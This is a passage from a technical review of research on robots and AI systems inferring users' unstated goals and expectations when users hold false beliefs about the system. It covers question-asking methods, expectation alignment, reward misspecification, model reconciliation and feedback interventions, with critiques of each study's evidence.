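In the first two cases the robot reports that no plan exists, and in the third it carries out the plan. In the tea example, the only thing the robot can't do is use the ladder. If the user says that using the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can look for another way to get the good leaves, perhaps with a long gripper. If it can move ladders, it would also put the ladder next to the cupboard, because that fact is still on its list. The method asks fewer questions partly because it does things that perhaps nobody wants.

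One question should be enough here. The formulas give asking about the ladder a value of 1, since either answer settles whether the robot can succeed. The value of every other question is only the probability that the ladder matters. However, Mechergui and Sreedharan report an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs, with a maximum of eight. This may be because the program used the ladder's weight of 1 as its probability. All the questions would then have the same value, and the robot would ask them in an arbitrary order. With eight facts to ask about, it would need 4.5 questions on average to reach the ladder.

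### Results on 25 planning problems

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five problems from each of five standard planning domains. They used each problem's original goal as the user's full goal and deleted one fact from it at random to get the stated goal. To create the user's false beliefs, they deleted preconditions and delete effects from the robot's model. A program answered every question correctly. They ran each problem ten times and compared the number of questions asked with the number a robot would need if it asked about every fact in the expected end state that the user had not already stated.

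| Domain | Problems that needed no questions | Average questions in the other problems | Facts the robot could have asked about in those problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 | 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 10.4 | 24.5 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 10.3 | 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 55 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could achieve everything the user expected, so it asked no questions. In one of these, the expected end state contained 69 unstated facts. In Blocksworld, the robot asked nearly every possible question, typically 6.4 out of 7. The hardest Rover problem took 29.3 questions out of a possible 55, far more than most people would tolerate for one task. The computation took at most about 35 seconds per problem, which is fast enough for a conversation.

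Most of the benefit came from the initial check for a plan that achieves everything. Whether ranking the questions helped is less clear. If only one of 55 facts could not be achieved and the robot asked in random order, it would need 28 questions on average, about the same as the 29.3 in the Rover problem. The paper compares the method only with asking about everything. A comparison with random order, using the same stopping rules, would show how much the ranking contributes.

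The tests also left out cases in which the robot has to give up. The robot could always achieve the full goal, and the simulated user never said yes to anything outside it, so the first two stopping rules never applied.

If the robot can't reproduce the expected end state, someone could also change its surroundings. In *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan measure the difference between the state a robot reaches and the state the user expected, and look for a small set of changes to the environment that reduces it. In the tea example, if the good leaves were moved to the bottom of the cupboard, the robot's shortest plan would produce the tea the user had in mind.

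### Would a real user say that the ladder matters?

If the robot asks, "Does it matter whether I use the ladder?", the correct answer is no, because the user only cares about the tea. But this user believes the ladder is the only way to get the good leaves, so they may well say yes, meaning that the robot will need it. The robot would then treat using the ladder as part of the goal and report that no plan exists, even if it could reach the leaves with a gripper.

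The user's false belief can therefore affect their answers, even though the method is designed to work around it. The method makes this worse by prioritizing facts the robot can't achieve, which are often the steps the user was wrong about. A single mistaken yes to one of them ends the search. A better question would separate the means from the end: "If I could get the good leaves without the ladder, would that be all right?" This tells the user that giving up the ladder doesn't necessarily mean giving up the good tea.

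Ordinary slips also matter when there are many questions. If a user gave the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 29 questions would be 44 per cent. Some mistakes would only make the robot do unnecessary work, but a wrong "no" could remove part of the real goal.

The simulated users erred only by overrating the robot or overlooking side effects, but real users also underrate robots. Someone who thinks the robot can't open the tin of good leaves may offer a plan that uses the poor ones. The plan's simulated end state would then contain no good leaves, so the robot would conclude that the user doesn't want them, even though it could have opened the tin. Mechergui and Sreedharan exclude this case by assuming that the plan achieves the user's full goal in the user's own model.

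They also assume that the robot knows that model exactly, and suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. If the robot wrongly thought that the user knew it couldn't climb, the plan would fail in the simulation as well, and there would be no end state to learn from.

Sikes and Sreedharan gave a version of the problem to small open language models. Another language model played the user, who had false beliefs about the starting state but not about the robot's abilities. Between one and five parts of the goal were hidden. The simulated user was a less reliable source of answers. It often listed the whole goal, but it sometimes added false information or denied that there were any further goals.

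Asking questions helped one model and not the other. Averaged over five domains, Gemma-4-26B identified the hidden goals exactly in 22 per cent of problems without questions and 35 per cent with them. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 34 per cent. After Qwen received replies to its questions, 36 per cent of its guesses included goals that the user didn't have, up from 11 per cent. A planning program that simulated the user's plan would at least have limited the candidate goals to facts in the plan's expected end state.

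### When the robot knows only part of what the user believes

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot knows the user's model exactly, and doesn't require a plan from the user. In its example, a tourist asks an AI guide for a route to an art museum. The tourist would also like to see the city centre, but doesn't mention it because they don't know about the metro and assume that any route crosses the river and goes through the centre. The guide knows about the metro and some roadworks, and picks a metro route.

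A bottleneck state is one that every possible route to the goal passes through. The method assumes that whatever the user wants but hasn't said is a bottleneck in the user's own model. The robot has a set of models the user might hold, collects the bottlenecks from all of them, and treats these as possible unstated subgoals.

To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the robot computes the best policy in a version of the task where the penalty for visiting that state exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, some route to the goal avoids the state. Probabilities don't affect the result, because a route counts if it is possible at all. The robot can therefore replace each uncertain action with several deterministic ones, one for each outcome. This leaves a finite number of models to check, even if the user could hold infinitely many beliefs about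 the probabilities.

The robot needs at least a rough idea of what the user believes. Tulli and colleagues call the need for a set of possible models a weak assumption, because the set could include every model that the states allow. A set that large would be of little practical use, because almost any state is a bottleneck in some model, so nearly every state would become a possible subgoal.

Once it has the candidates, the robot works out which combinations of them it can visit on the way to the goal. If it can visit them all, it asks no questions. Otherwise it plans its questions as a Markov decision process with a large penalty for each question. It stops asking when it can satisfy all the candidates that the user hasn't ruled out, or when it can't satisfy the ones the user has confirmed.

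The paper includes a proof that the robot should begin by asking about the states it can't reach. It has to rule out every one of these before it can be sure of success, and it can stop as soon as the user says they want one. However, the 2025 version of the paper treats yes and no as equally likely, and the result depends on this assumption or a similar one. Suppose the guide can't use a ferry because it is closed, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the tourist wants to take it. The guide can include either a market or a park, but not both, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the tourist wants each. Asking about the ferry first takes about 3.0 questions on average, because the guide will almost always need to ask about the market and the park as well. Asking about the market and the park first takes about 2.0, because the tourist will almost always say yes to both, which is enough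 to show that the guide can't satisfy them.

The method would find the good tea leaves without a plan from the user if the user has forgotten about the poor leaves, because good leaves are then a bottleneck in the user's model. But if the user knows about the poor leaves and just expects the robot to have better taste, good leaves aren't a bottleneck and the robot won't consider them. The user's ladder plan would reveal the good leaves in both cases.

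### Fewer questions in small grids

Tulli and colleagues tested the method in four kinds of grid world, with 20 possible user models for the smaller grids and three runs for each setting. The table compares the average number of questions with the number needed to ask about every bottleneck.

| Environment | 4 × 4 grid | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 instead of 3.9 | 3.8 instead of 6.8 | 3.2 instead of 11.6 |
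| Four rooms | 2.0 instead of 3.7 | 3.2 instead of 3.7 | 3.2 instead of 3.2 |
| Puddles | 3.3 instead of 4.8 | 4.3 instead of 7.7 | 3.2 instead of 11.6 |
| Rocks | 2.5 instead of 4.8 | 4.1 instead of 6.9 | 3.2 instead of 11.6 |

The savings were largest in the 8 × 8 grids, except in the four-room world, where there were none. The results varied a lot between runs, and the significance tests appear to compare running times rather than numbers of questions. The paper also lists the reduction for the smallest four-room grid as zero, which doesn't fit a fall from 3.7 to 2.0.

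Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Filtering out the subgoals the robot couldn't achieve took over five minutes in a grid of only 64 cells, and even a simple kitchen has far more states than that.

### What people said when a robot asked

The paper also reports a study in which 54 people compared a robot that asked about everything with one that asked a single question chosen by the method. In one scenario, participants wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way, and believed they had to take a ferry. In the other, they asked for coffee and expected dark roast because they thought the robot couldn't get to the light roast. They saw each robot's questions and a video of it doing the task, then said which one they would buy.

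About 69 per cent of participants chose the robot that asked one question (p = 0.009). The preference was clearer in the museum scenario, where the other robot asked 22 questions (20 of 28 people, p = 0.03), than in the coffee scenario, where it asked five (17 of 26, p = 0.16). This is evidence that people prefer to be asked fewer questions. The experiment doesn't test whether the method can discover what someone wants, because the researchers gave the participants their goals.

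The participants' answers are more relevant to whether the method would work. Only 68 per cent of them matched the best way of carrying out the task. Nearly everyone was wrong about loading the coffee beans, and 86 per cent were wrong about visiting one of the stations. Tulli and colleagues take these errors as a sign that people's models differ from the robot's, the situation the method is meant for. But the method also assumes that users always answer correctly, and these results suggest that they often don't.

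The wording of the questions may contribute to the mistakes. In the paper's illustration, the robot says that it can't reach a subgoal and asks, "is this necessary?" Someone who believes that the ferry is the only way to the museum could say yes to the port without wanting to see it. The robot could instead ask, "If there were another way to the museum, would you still want to go past the port?" The study didn't compare different wordings, so we don't know how many of the mistakes this would prevent.

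## Is it enough to recover the user's true reward function?

If a user's model of the robot is wrong, the robot could recover the user's true reward function perfectly and still do something the user never wanted. This is because users judge a reward function by the behaviour it would produce in their own model of the robot. Many reward-learning methods try to recover the true reward function, assuming that a robot that maximises it will do what the user wants.

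Mechergui and Sreedharan presented a framework for this problem, called expectation alignment, at NeurIPS 2024. In their framework, the user chooses a reward function to get the behaviour they expect from the robot. The robot should meet those expectations and treat the reward function only as evidence of what they are.

### Expectations as limits on visits

In this framework, an expectation is a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. The visit frequency of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

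$$x^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

which is the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. If a robot reaches its charger exactly once, after ten steps, the charger's frequency is $\gamma^{10}$, or about 0.35 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

A user who never wants the robot on the stairs expects it to visit them with a frequency of 0, and a user who wants it to reach the lift expects a frequency above 0 there. A limit can also apply to several states together, such as requiring the robot to visit at least one of two exits.

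A reward function is sufficient for the user if every policy they think the robot might choose would meet all their expectations in their own model. It is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the robot's model would violate at least one expectation. So a user can write a reward function that is sufficient in their own model but still misspecified. The definition also covers users who understand the robot's abilities but don't foresee which policy it will choose, like the user who asked for tea.

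If users were asked to list their expectations, the list could be very long, and they would probably leave out whatever they think can't happen. Someone who doesn't know that a robot can jump onto the table won't think to forbid it.

### Two switches

The paper's first theorem is that some tasks have no reward function that is both sufficient in the user's model and free of misspecification in the robot's. This is trivially true if the robot can't do what the user wants, because then every reward function fails. The theorem is more interesting if the robot could meet the expectations in both models.

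Mechergui and Sreedharan prove it with an example of two switches, which works roughly as follows. One switch takes the robot to a safe state and the other takes it to a state it must avoid. The user thinks the left switch is the safe one, but in the robot's model it is the right one. If $r$ is the reward for pressing a switch, the user's model requires

$$r(\text{left}) > r(\text{right}),$$

and the robot's model requires the opposite. No reward function can satisfy both.

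This proof works only if pressing a switch is the only way to earn a reward. If the safe state can also carry a reward, the user can give 1 point for being there and 0 for everything else. The robot would then press the left switch under the user's model and the right switch under its own, reaching the safe state in each case.

An earlier version of the paper, *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024), has a different proof. In its example, the user wants the robot to visit at least one of a set of places. In the user's model, some of these are safe, but at the others the robot might slip into a state it should avoid. In the robot's model, the safe and unsafe places are swapped. Sreedharan and Mechergui argue that the user would have to reward different places in the two models. But one reward function can work here too, if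 it rewards all the places equally and heavily penalizes the state the robot might slip into.

The theorem is still true for rewards that depend only on states, but it needs another example. Suppose a security robot has to check both the kitchen and the study. The user thinks the door next to its charger leads to the kitchen, but it actually leads to the study. After leaving the charger, the robot can stay in the room it enters or move between the two rooms, and the reward function can only give points for each minute in a room. In the user's model, the robot arrives in the kitchen, so the study has to earn more points or the robot could stay put. In reality it arrives in the study, so the kitchen has to earn more, and no choice of points works in both models.

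This difficulty arises because the state records only where the robot is. If it also recorded which rooms the robot had checked, the user could give points for having checked both, and that reward would work in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan similarly suggest adding memory to the state when a user cares about the order of visits.

The theorem shows that there isn't always a single reward function that works in both environments. Methods such as inverse reward design look for such a function, so they can't work for every task. But the theorem doesn't show that they fail when the user's wishes concern an outcome that the state describes, so the paper's conclusion that the theorem rules them out is too strong.

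Expectations also have limits. Suppose a user is happy for a robot to keep left in every corridor or keep right in every corridor, but doesn't want it to switch sides. If a reward function makes both habits optimal, either side is optimal in each corridor, so switching is optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) studies which tasks a reward function can express when the environment is fixed, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives examples where a single reward function is not enough. Visit frequencies don't solve the corridor problem, because a robot that picks a side at random in each corridor visits each side as often, on average, as one that picks a side at random at the start and keeps to it.

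### Rewards for results and rewards for actions

In the two-switch example, a reward for pressing the left switch depends on the user's false belief about the wiring, but a reward for reaching the safe state lets the robot use its own dynamics model to work out how to get there. Statements about outcomes therefore tend to transfer between models better than statements about actions.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) supports this with research on a related problem. It studies programs that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour under one set of dynamics and then use it under another. If the expert presses the left switch every time, "1 point for the safe state" and "1 point for pressing left" explain the behaviour equally well. But if someone then swaps the wires, only the reward for the safe state leads to the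 right action.

The general form of the problem comes from reward shaping, which adds hints to a reward function without changing the optimal policy. If $\Phi(s)$ is any number attached to state $s$, the shaped reward is

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The added terms reward the robot for moving towards states with a high $\Phi$. A program that learns a reward for each state and action has to fill in the next state $s'$ using the old dynamics, which then become part of the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

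They tested this on random tasks with 16 states. A program restricted to rewards that depend only on the state recovered the true reward function, and its policy was still optimal when they changed the dynamics. A program whose rewards could also depend on the action did only slightly better than chance after the change. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and then they shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to crawl forwards and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a program that used the true reward function. A policy copied from the original robot scored −58.8.

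These experts were programs that had learned to act well in the original environment, not people with false beliefs. But the situation is similar if we treat the user's model as the original environment and the robot's as the new one.

Knowing that the user's reward depends only on states isn't always enough to recover it. Fu and colleagues prove that their program recovers such a reward, up to a constant, when each action has one definite result and the dynamics connect the states in a certain way. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another version of the second condition, based on the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities. Recovery is harder when the results of actions depend on chance. The warehouse user who disliked falling and the one who disliked the edge made the same choices, although both had rewards that depended only on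 states.

### What the user never thought to rule out

A reward for the right outcome can still leave out things the user cares about. Sikes and Sreedharan give the example of a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay their rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. Instead, it pays immediately from their current account. This achieves the outcome the customer asked for, but it empties the account and leads to overdraft fees.

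One reward function could work in both models here. It might give 10 points for paying the rent and subtract 20 for an overdraft fee. However, the customer believes the payment will go on the card, so the fee never comes up in their model, and a reward function without the penalty would lead to the same behaviour there. If the customer writes that one, a method that looks for reward functions that explain this choice has no evidence about the penalty, so the chatbot can't use the customer's model to find the reward function that works in both.

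The same problem occurs in one of Mechergui and Sreedharan's environments, where a robot can reach some places more easily by using a movable walkway. The user doesn't know this, so their reward function doesn't mention the walkway. They might not mind if the robot used it, or they might need it to stay where it is. The robot can't tell which from the reward function, so it has to treat the walkway as something the user might forbid.

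### Working backwards from the reward function

The paper's method looks for two kinds of expectation: goal states, which need a visit frequency above 0, and forbidden states, which need a frequency of exactly 0. The robot already knows the user's model and the reward function they wrote. It assumes the user expects it to choose an optimal policy, but if there are several, it doesn't know which one the user expects.

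Since the user considers the reward function sufficient, every optimal policy in their model must reach all the goals and avoid all the forbidden states. A state that even one optimal policy visits can't be forbidden, and a state that even one optimal policy skips can't be a goal. This leaves two lists:

- possible forbidden states, which no optimal policy in the user's model visits
- possible goals, which every optimal policy in the user's model visits

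Suppose the user's model has two equally short routes to a lift, one through the post room and one through the canteen. The lift is a possible goal, and the walkway and everywhere else off the two routes are possible forbidden states. The post room and the canteen are neither possible goals nor possible forbidden states.

People often use rewards to guide the robot along the way, so a high reward may mark a step towards the goal rather than something they want for its own sake. They also tend to leave out states that they think the robot is certain to reach or can't reach at all. Treating states with high rewards as goals and states with low rewards as forbidden would be simpler, but it would ignore both habits.

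The robot finds the two lists with linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the frequencies $x(s,a)$ with which the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. For these to describe a possible policy in the user's model, they have to satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\, T^H(s \mid s',a')$$

for every state. Here $T^H$ is the user's version of the dynamics, and $\delta(s,s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The equation says that visits to a state come from starting there or from arriving from another state. A further constraint keeps only the optimal policies, by requiring the total reward to equal the best possible value:

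$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) = V^*(s_0).$$

To test whether a state could be forbidden, the program searches for an optimal policy that visits it as often as possible. If the highest frequency is 0, the state is possibly forbidden. To test whether a state could be a goal, the program searches for an optimal policy that never visits it. If there isn't one, the state is a possible goal. An 11-by-11 grid has 121 states, so it needs up to 242 tests.

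The robot then switches to its own dynamics and looks for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possible forbidden state. If there is one, it doesn't need to ask the user anything. Otherwise, it finds a policy that breaks these requirements as little as possible and asks the user about the states where the conflicts occur. If the user confirms that a state is a goal or forbidden, the robot treats this as a strict requirement. If not, it drops the state from the list. Either way, it then searches for a policy again.

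### A requirement that every policy meets

To measure the conflicts, the final linear program gives each listed state a variable $d_i \ge 0$ and minimises the sum of these variables. For a possible forbidden state, $d_i$ equals the visit frequency. For a possible goal, the paper prints the requirement as

$$\sum_a x(s_i,a) + d_i \ge 0,$$

and once the user has confirmed a goal, the requirement is $\sum_a x(s_i,a) \ge 0$. But visit frequencies are never negative, so every policy meets both conditions, including one that never goes near the goal. Taken literally, the program could tell the robot to stand still at its starting point, if it is able to, and report that it had met every expectation.

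The slip may have arisen because standard linear programs can't use strict inequalities such as "greater than 0". The usual solution is to replace the 0 with a small positive threshold. The choice of threshold matters because of discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a single visit after 50 steps has a frequency of only about 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 would make the robot treat a goal that far away as unreachable unless it could stay there or return. The same threshold would accept a policy with only a 3 per cent chance of making a single visit to a goal ten steps away.

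The program could also cause difficulties even with a sensible threshold, because it minimises the discounted frequency of visits to doubtful states rather than the number of questions. Suppose one route crosses a doubtful state at the first step and another crosses three at steps 20 to 22. The total frequency is 0.9 for the first route and 0.33 for the second, so the program chooses the second and asks three questions where one might have been enough.

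The program also leaves out the reward. If the route the user expects is open, the robot has no reason to ask to use the walkway, even if the walkway would be much faster. This is cautious, but a user who would have been happy with the faster route never hears about it.

The appendix extends the method to users who may expect a policy that is good but not optimal. A state could then be forbidden if at least one good-enough policy avoids it, and a goal if at least one visits it. Many states would meet both conditions, and the robot would have to ask about each one, because the state might be forbidden or might be a goal. The extension could therefore need far more questions than the original method.

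### Tests on five kinds of grid

Sreedharan and Mechergui tested the method in five kinds of grid world, with four sizes of each and five random versions of each size. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen states. The user's model was wrong about one feature of each world, such as the walkway, the position of obstacles or puddles, or which doors and paths the robot could use. The table shows averages for the smallest and largest grids. Its last column shows the violations from a modified version of inverse reward design.

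| Environment | Grid | Questions | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by the modified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 4 × 4 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 138.6 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 4 × 4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 134.5 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 5 × 5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225.0 | 1.0 |
| Puddles | 5 × 5 | 3.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 132.5 | 1.3 |
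| Maze | 3 × 3 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35.3 | 1.4 |

The method asked between about 1 and 14 questions on average and took less than four minutes even in the largest grids. The researchers compare the number of questions with the number of states, but a robot that asks about all 121 cells of a grid is a weak baseline. The number of questions also varied widely between versions of the same task. In the 9-by-9 walkway grids, for example, the average was 4.5 with a standard deviation of 4.8.

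The modified inverse reward design violated expectations in almost all cases, but it left out much of the original method, including the calculation of how probable each reward function was. Instead, it took the new method's two lists, of possible goals and possible forbidden states, gave the goals a high reward and the forbidden states a negative one, and found the best policy. It also couldn't ask questions. The comparison therefore mostly shows that asking about doubtful states works better than guessing, and provides little evidence about inverse reward design itself.

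The other comparison was with minimax-regret querying, in which users say which side effects they would allow. It solved none of the problems within 30 minutes because it had to calculate an exponential number of policies. The researchers had marked every feature as unknown, which made the test hard for a method that can normally rely on some explicit permissions. The result shows that the method doesn't scale to these problems, but not that its questions are worse.

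The tests don't provide evidence for the theorem either. Their rewards depended only on states, and each task was to reach one goal while avoiding forbidden states. If a safe route exists in both models, a reward for the goal and large penalties for the forbidden states would work in both. The tasks were difficult because the robot didn't know which states were forbidden.

The robot also received the user's exact model, and a program answered its questions. A real user might misunderstand the questions, as with the ladder in the tea example, and confirm that a doorway is a goal only because they think every route goes through it.

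### Later work

Sikes and Sreedharan wrote in November 2026 that research on misalignment caused by false beliefs about the system remains limited. The closest extension of expectation alignment is the work on museum routes by Tulli and colleagues, who define success more strictly. Under expectation alignment, a policy that passes the port one time in a hundred would satisfy "frequency above 0", but Tulli and colleagues require every route the policy could take to the museum to pass the port.

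*Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024), an early version of Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan's paper on changing a robot's surroundings, compares its search for suitable changes with a naive search. On several block-stacking and depot problems, the paper's search took about a fifth to a quarter as long.

*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (ICML 2026) uses the same name for a different idea. It extracts users' expectations from real conversations with language models and tests whether the models' answers meet them. Such a benchmark could help show what people expect, but unlike the linear programs, it doesn't need to start from a model of what each user believes the system can do.

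## Should the system correct the user's beliefs instead?

Inference methods leave the user's false beliefs in place and work around them. A system could instead correct them. The warehouse robot could explain that it never falls off the loading dock, and the vacuum could explain that hardwood traps it. If the user believed the explanation, the matched-dynamics assumption would hold for their later answers, and the system could interpret those answers with the standard methods.

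### The smallest explanation that makes a plan look right

Model reconciliation is a method for explaining a robot's plans by correcting the user's model of the robot. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start with a plan $\pi^*$ that is the cheapest in the robot's own model but not in the user's model, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$. The robot looks for a set $\mathcal{E}$ of corrections, all true in its own model, that would make the plan the cheapest in the user's model too:

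$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}) = \min_\pi C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}).$$

Here $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $\mathcal{M}$. The smallest such set is called a minimally complete explanation.

Their example uses the robot that may topple unless it tucks its arm and lowers its torso before moving. It has to carry a block to another place, and tucking its arm also lowers its torso. The robot therefore plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The user knows none of this and expects the robot to skip the tucking. The user needs only one correction, which is that the robot has to tuck its arm before it moves. Every plan in the user's corrected model includes tucking, so the robot's plan is the shortest.

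This explanation can stop working if the user learns more. If they learn that the torso also has to be low, but not that tucking lowers it, they will expect a separate crouching step. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest one that still works whatever else the user learns about the robot. Here it consists of two facts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it.

The user still doesn't know that the arm has to be tucked, so they would think the robot could crouch and then move with its arm out, which would topple it. An explanation can therefore justify one plan but leave the user with a false belief that would distort their next answer. To get reliable feedback, a system should choose its corrections based on the questions it is about to ask, which these algorithms weren't designed to do.

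The program searches for an explanation by starting from the user's model and changing one fact at a time. In block-stacking and rover problems with ten differences between the two models, one to three corrections were enough. On another set of block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

The method also assumes that the robot knows the user's model. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) allows the robot to be unsure of that model, but leaves open how the robot would learn it. Not knowing the user's model is probably less of a problem for correction than for inference. A robot that explains something the user already knows wastes a little time, but it may learn the wrong preference if it misjudges the user's beliefs when interpreting an answer.

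### Do people understand the explanations?

In a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method in a mock rescue. The 27 participants played a commander with an old map of a damaged building, while the robot inside had data on which paths were blocked. For each of 12 maps, the participants judged whether the robot's plan was the best possible or just good enough. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation.

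Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. The reported accuracy covers only these people, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Participants judged whether a plan was efficient, not whether they liked the result, so the study is only indirect evidence about preference feedback.

People may need even less information than the algorithm provides. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), a program learned from 38 people which of a robot's steps puzzled them after different explanations. It predicted that telling people only that fragile boxes need inspection at station 1 would be enough to explain why the robot went there. People could infer that the box was fragile. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some equally short explanations more than others.

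### Acting as the user expects

In explicable planning, the robot changes its behaviour instead of the user's beliefs. It looks for a plan it can carry out that is close to the best plan in the user's model. Such a plan can be less efficient than the robot's own best plan. In the rescue study, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an explanation of 2.5 facts. Plans that matched the commander's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact.

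Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the robot choose between these options by minimising

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha\,\bigl(C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R) - C^*\bigr),$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of facts to explain, $C^*$ is the cost of the robot's best plan, and $\alpha$ is how much the extra cost of a plan matters compared with explaining a fact. As an illustration, suppose the averages from the rescue study all described one task. At $\alpha = 1$, the three options score 2.5, 10.5 and 4, so the robot should follow its own best plan and explain it. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the compromise is best, with a score of 1.9. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the robot should do what the commander expects. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) later combined both approaches in a single planning problem, which a program can solve faster than it can search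 through possible models.

Explicable planning may be a good way to avoid alarming people, but it does not help a system learn what they want. If the warehouse robot takes the long path because the user expects it to, the user will probably rate it highly and never see that the edge is safe. The robot also can't act as expected if the user expects something impossible, such as climbing a ladder. In the rescue study, when the plan was the best one on people's own map, they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

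### Changing how people give feedback

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to bring people's answers closer to what a learning program assumes. Participants compared short routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and the destination added 50. Before starting, everyone learned these rewards and how the vehicle moved.

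The study tests whether people can learn to judge clips in a particular way, mainly by partial return (the total reward within the clip) or by regret (how far the moves fall short of the best available ones). It therefore doesn't test whether false beliefs about a system can be corrected.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three kinds of intervention:

- Some people saw the partial return or regret of each clip on the screen.
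- Some learned to calculate one of these scores and practised using it.
- Some saw a different question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret).

The table shows whether people's answers fitted the intended score better than the control group's answers did.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
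|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 39 to 43 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | No clear difference |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly better (p < 0.05) | Slightly better, not significant |

In a further test, with 10 people per group, the vehicle could enter tunnels that took it to a random place. The researchers reused the "better decision-making" question and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", but neither had a significant effect in the intended direction. They had chosen the new question to encourage a score other than regret, but it significantly moved people towards regret.

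The p-values from the small groups probably overstate the certainty. The tests compare individual answers, and ten people who answer 50 questions each provide less evidence than 500 people who answer one each.

The interventions usually improved the reward functions that a program learned from people's answers. The main exception was training people to use partial return, which made their answers fit the score but led to comparatively poor reward functions. Showing people the score was the most reliable intervention, but it is impractical because a designer who could calculate the score would already know the reward function. Training is more realistic, but it can be tiring. People who had learned to calculate regret and then learned a second game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return.

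### Telling raters what the system can do

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limits as well as showing them its current policy. These two kinds of information go out of date at different rates. A vacuum's poor grip on hardwood will be the same after training, so the designer only has to mention it once. A car's driving may improve, so the designer should replace the videos of it after each round of training and tell labellers what improvement to expect.

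Telling people how their answers will be used can change those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a study by Treiman and colleagues in which people who thought they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted. A program that treats such answers as ordinary preferences could interpret them wrongly, even if the labellers know exactly what the system can do.

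### Users who don't believe the correction

Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching a system is always enough to correct a false belief. They cite a 1987 article by the psychologist Paul Slovic to support the claim that beliefs about risk often resist contrary evidence. They also suggest that people may attribute a surprising result to something else. For example, someone who sees the warehouse robot cross safely may decide it was lucky.

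Suppose the user's estimate of a 0.2 chance of a fall is as firm as if they had already seen two falls in ten crossings. After $n$ more crossings, all safe, a simple Bayesian estimate of the risk is $2/(10+n)$. The user prefers the edge path only if they put the risk below 4 per cent, so they would need to see more than 40 safe crossings.

The elf experiment is more encouraging. A short message about the ground changed people's ratings of the risk, even when it contradicted the pictures. But these people had just encountered the elf's world and had no personal stake in it. A warehouse worker who has seen a robot fall would probably be harder to persuade.

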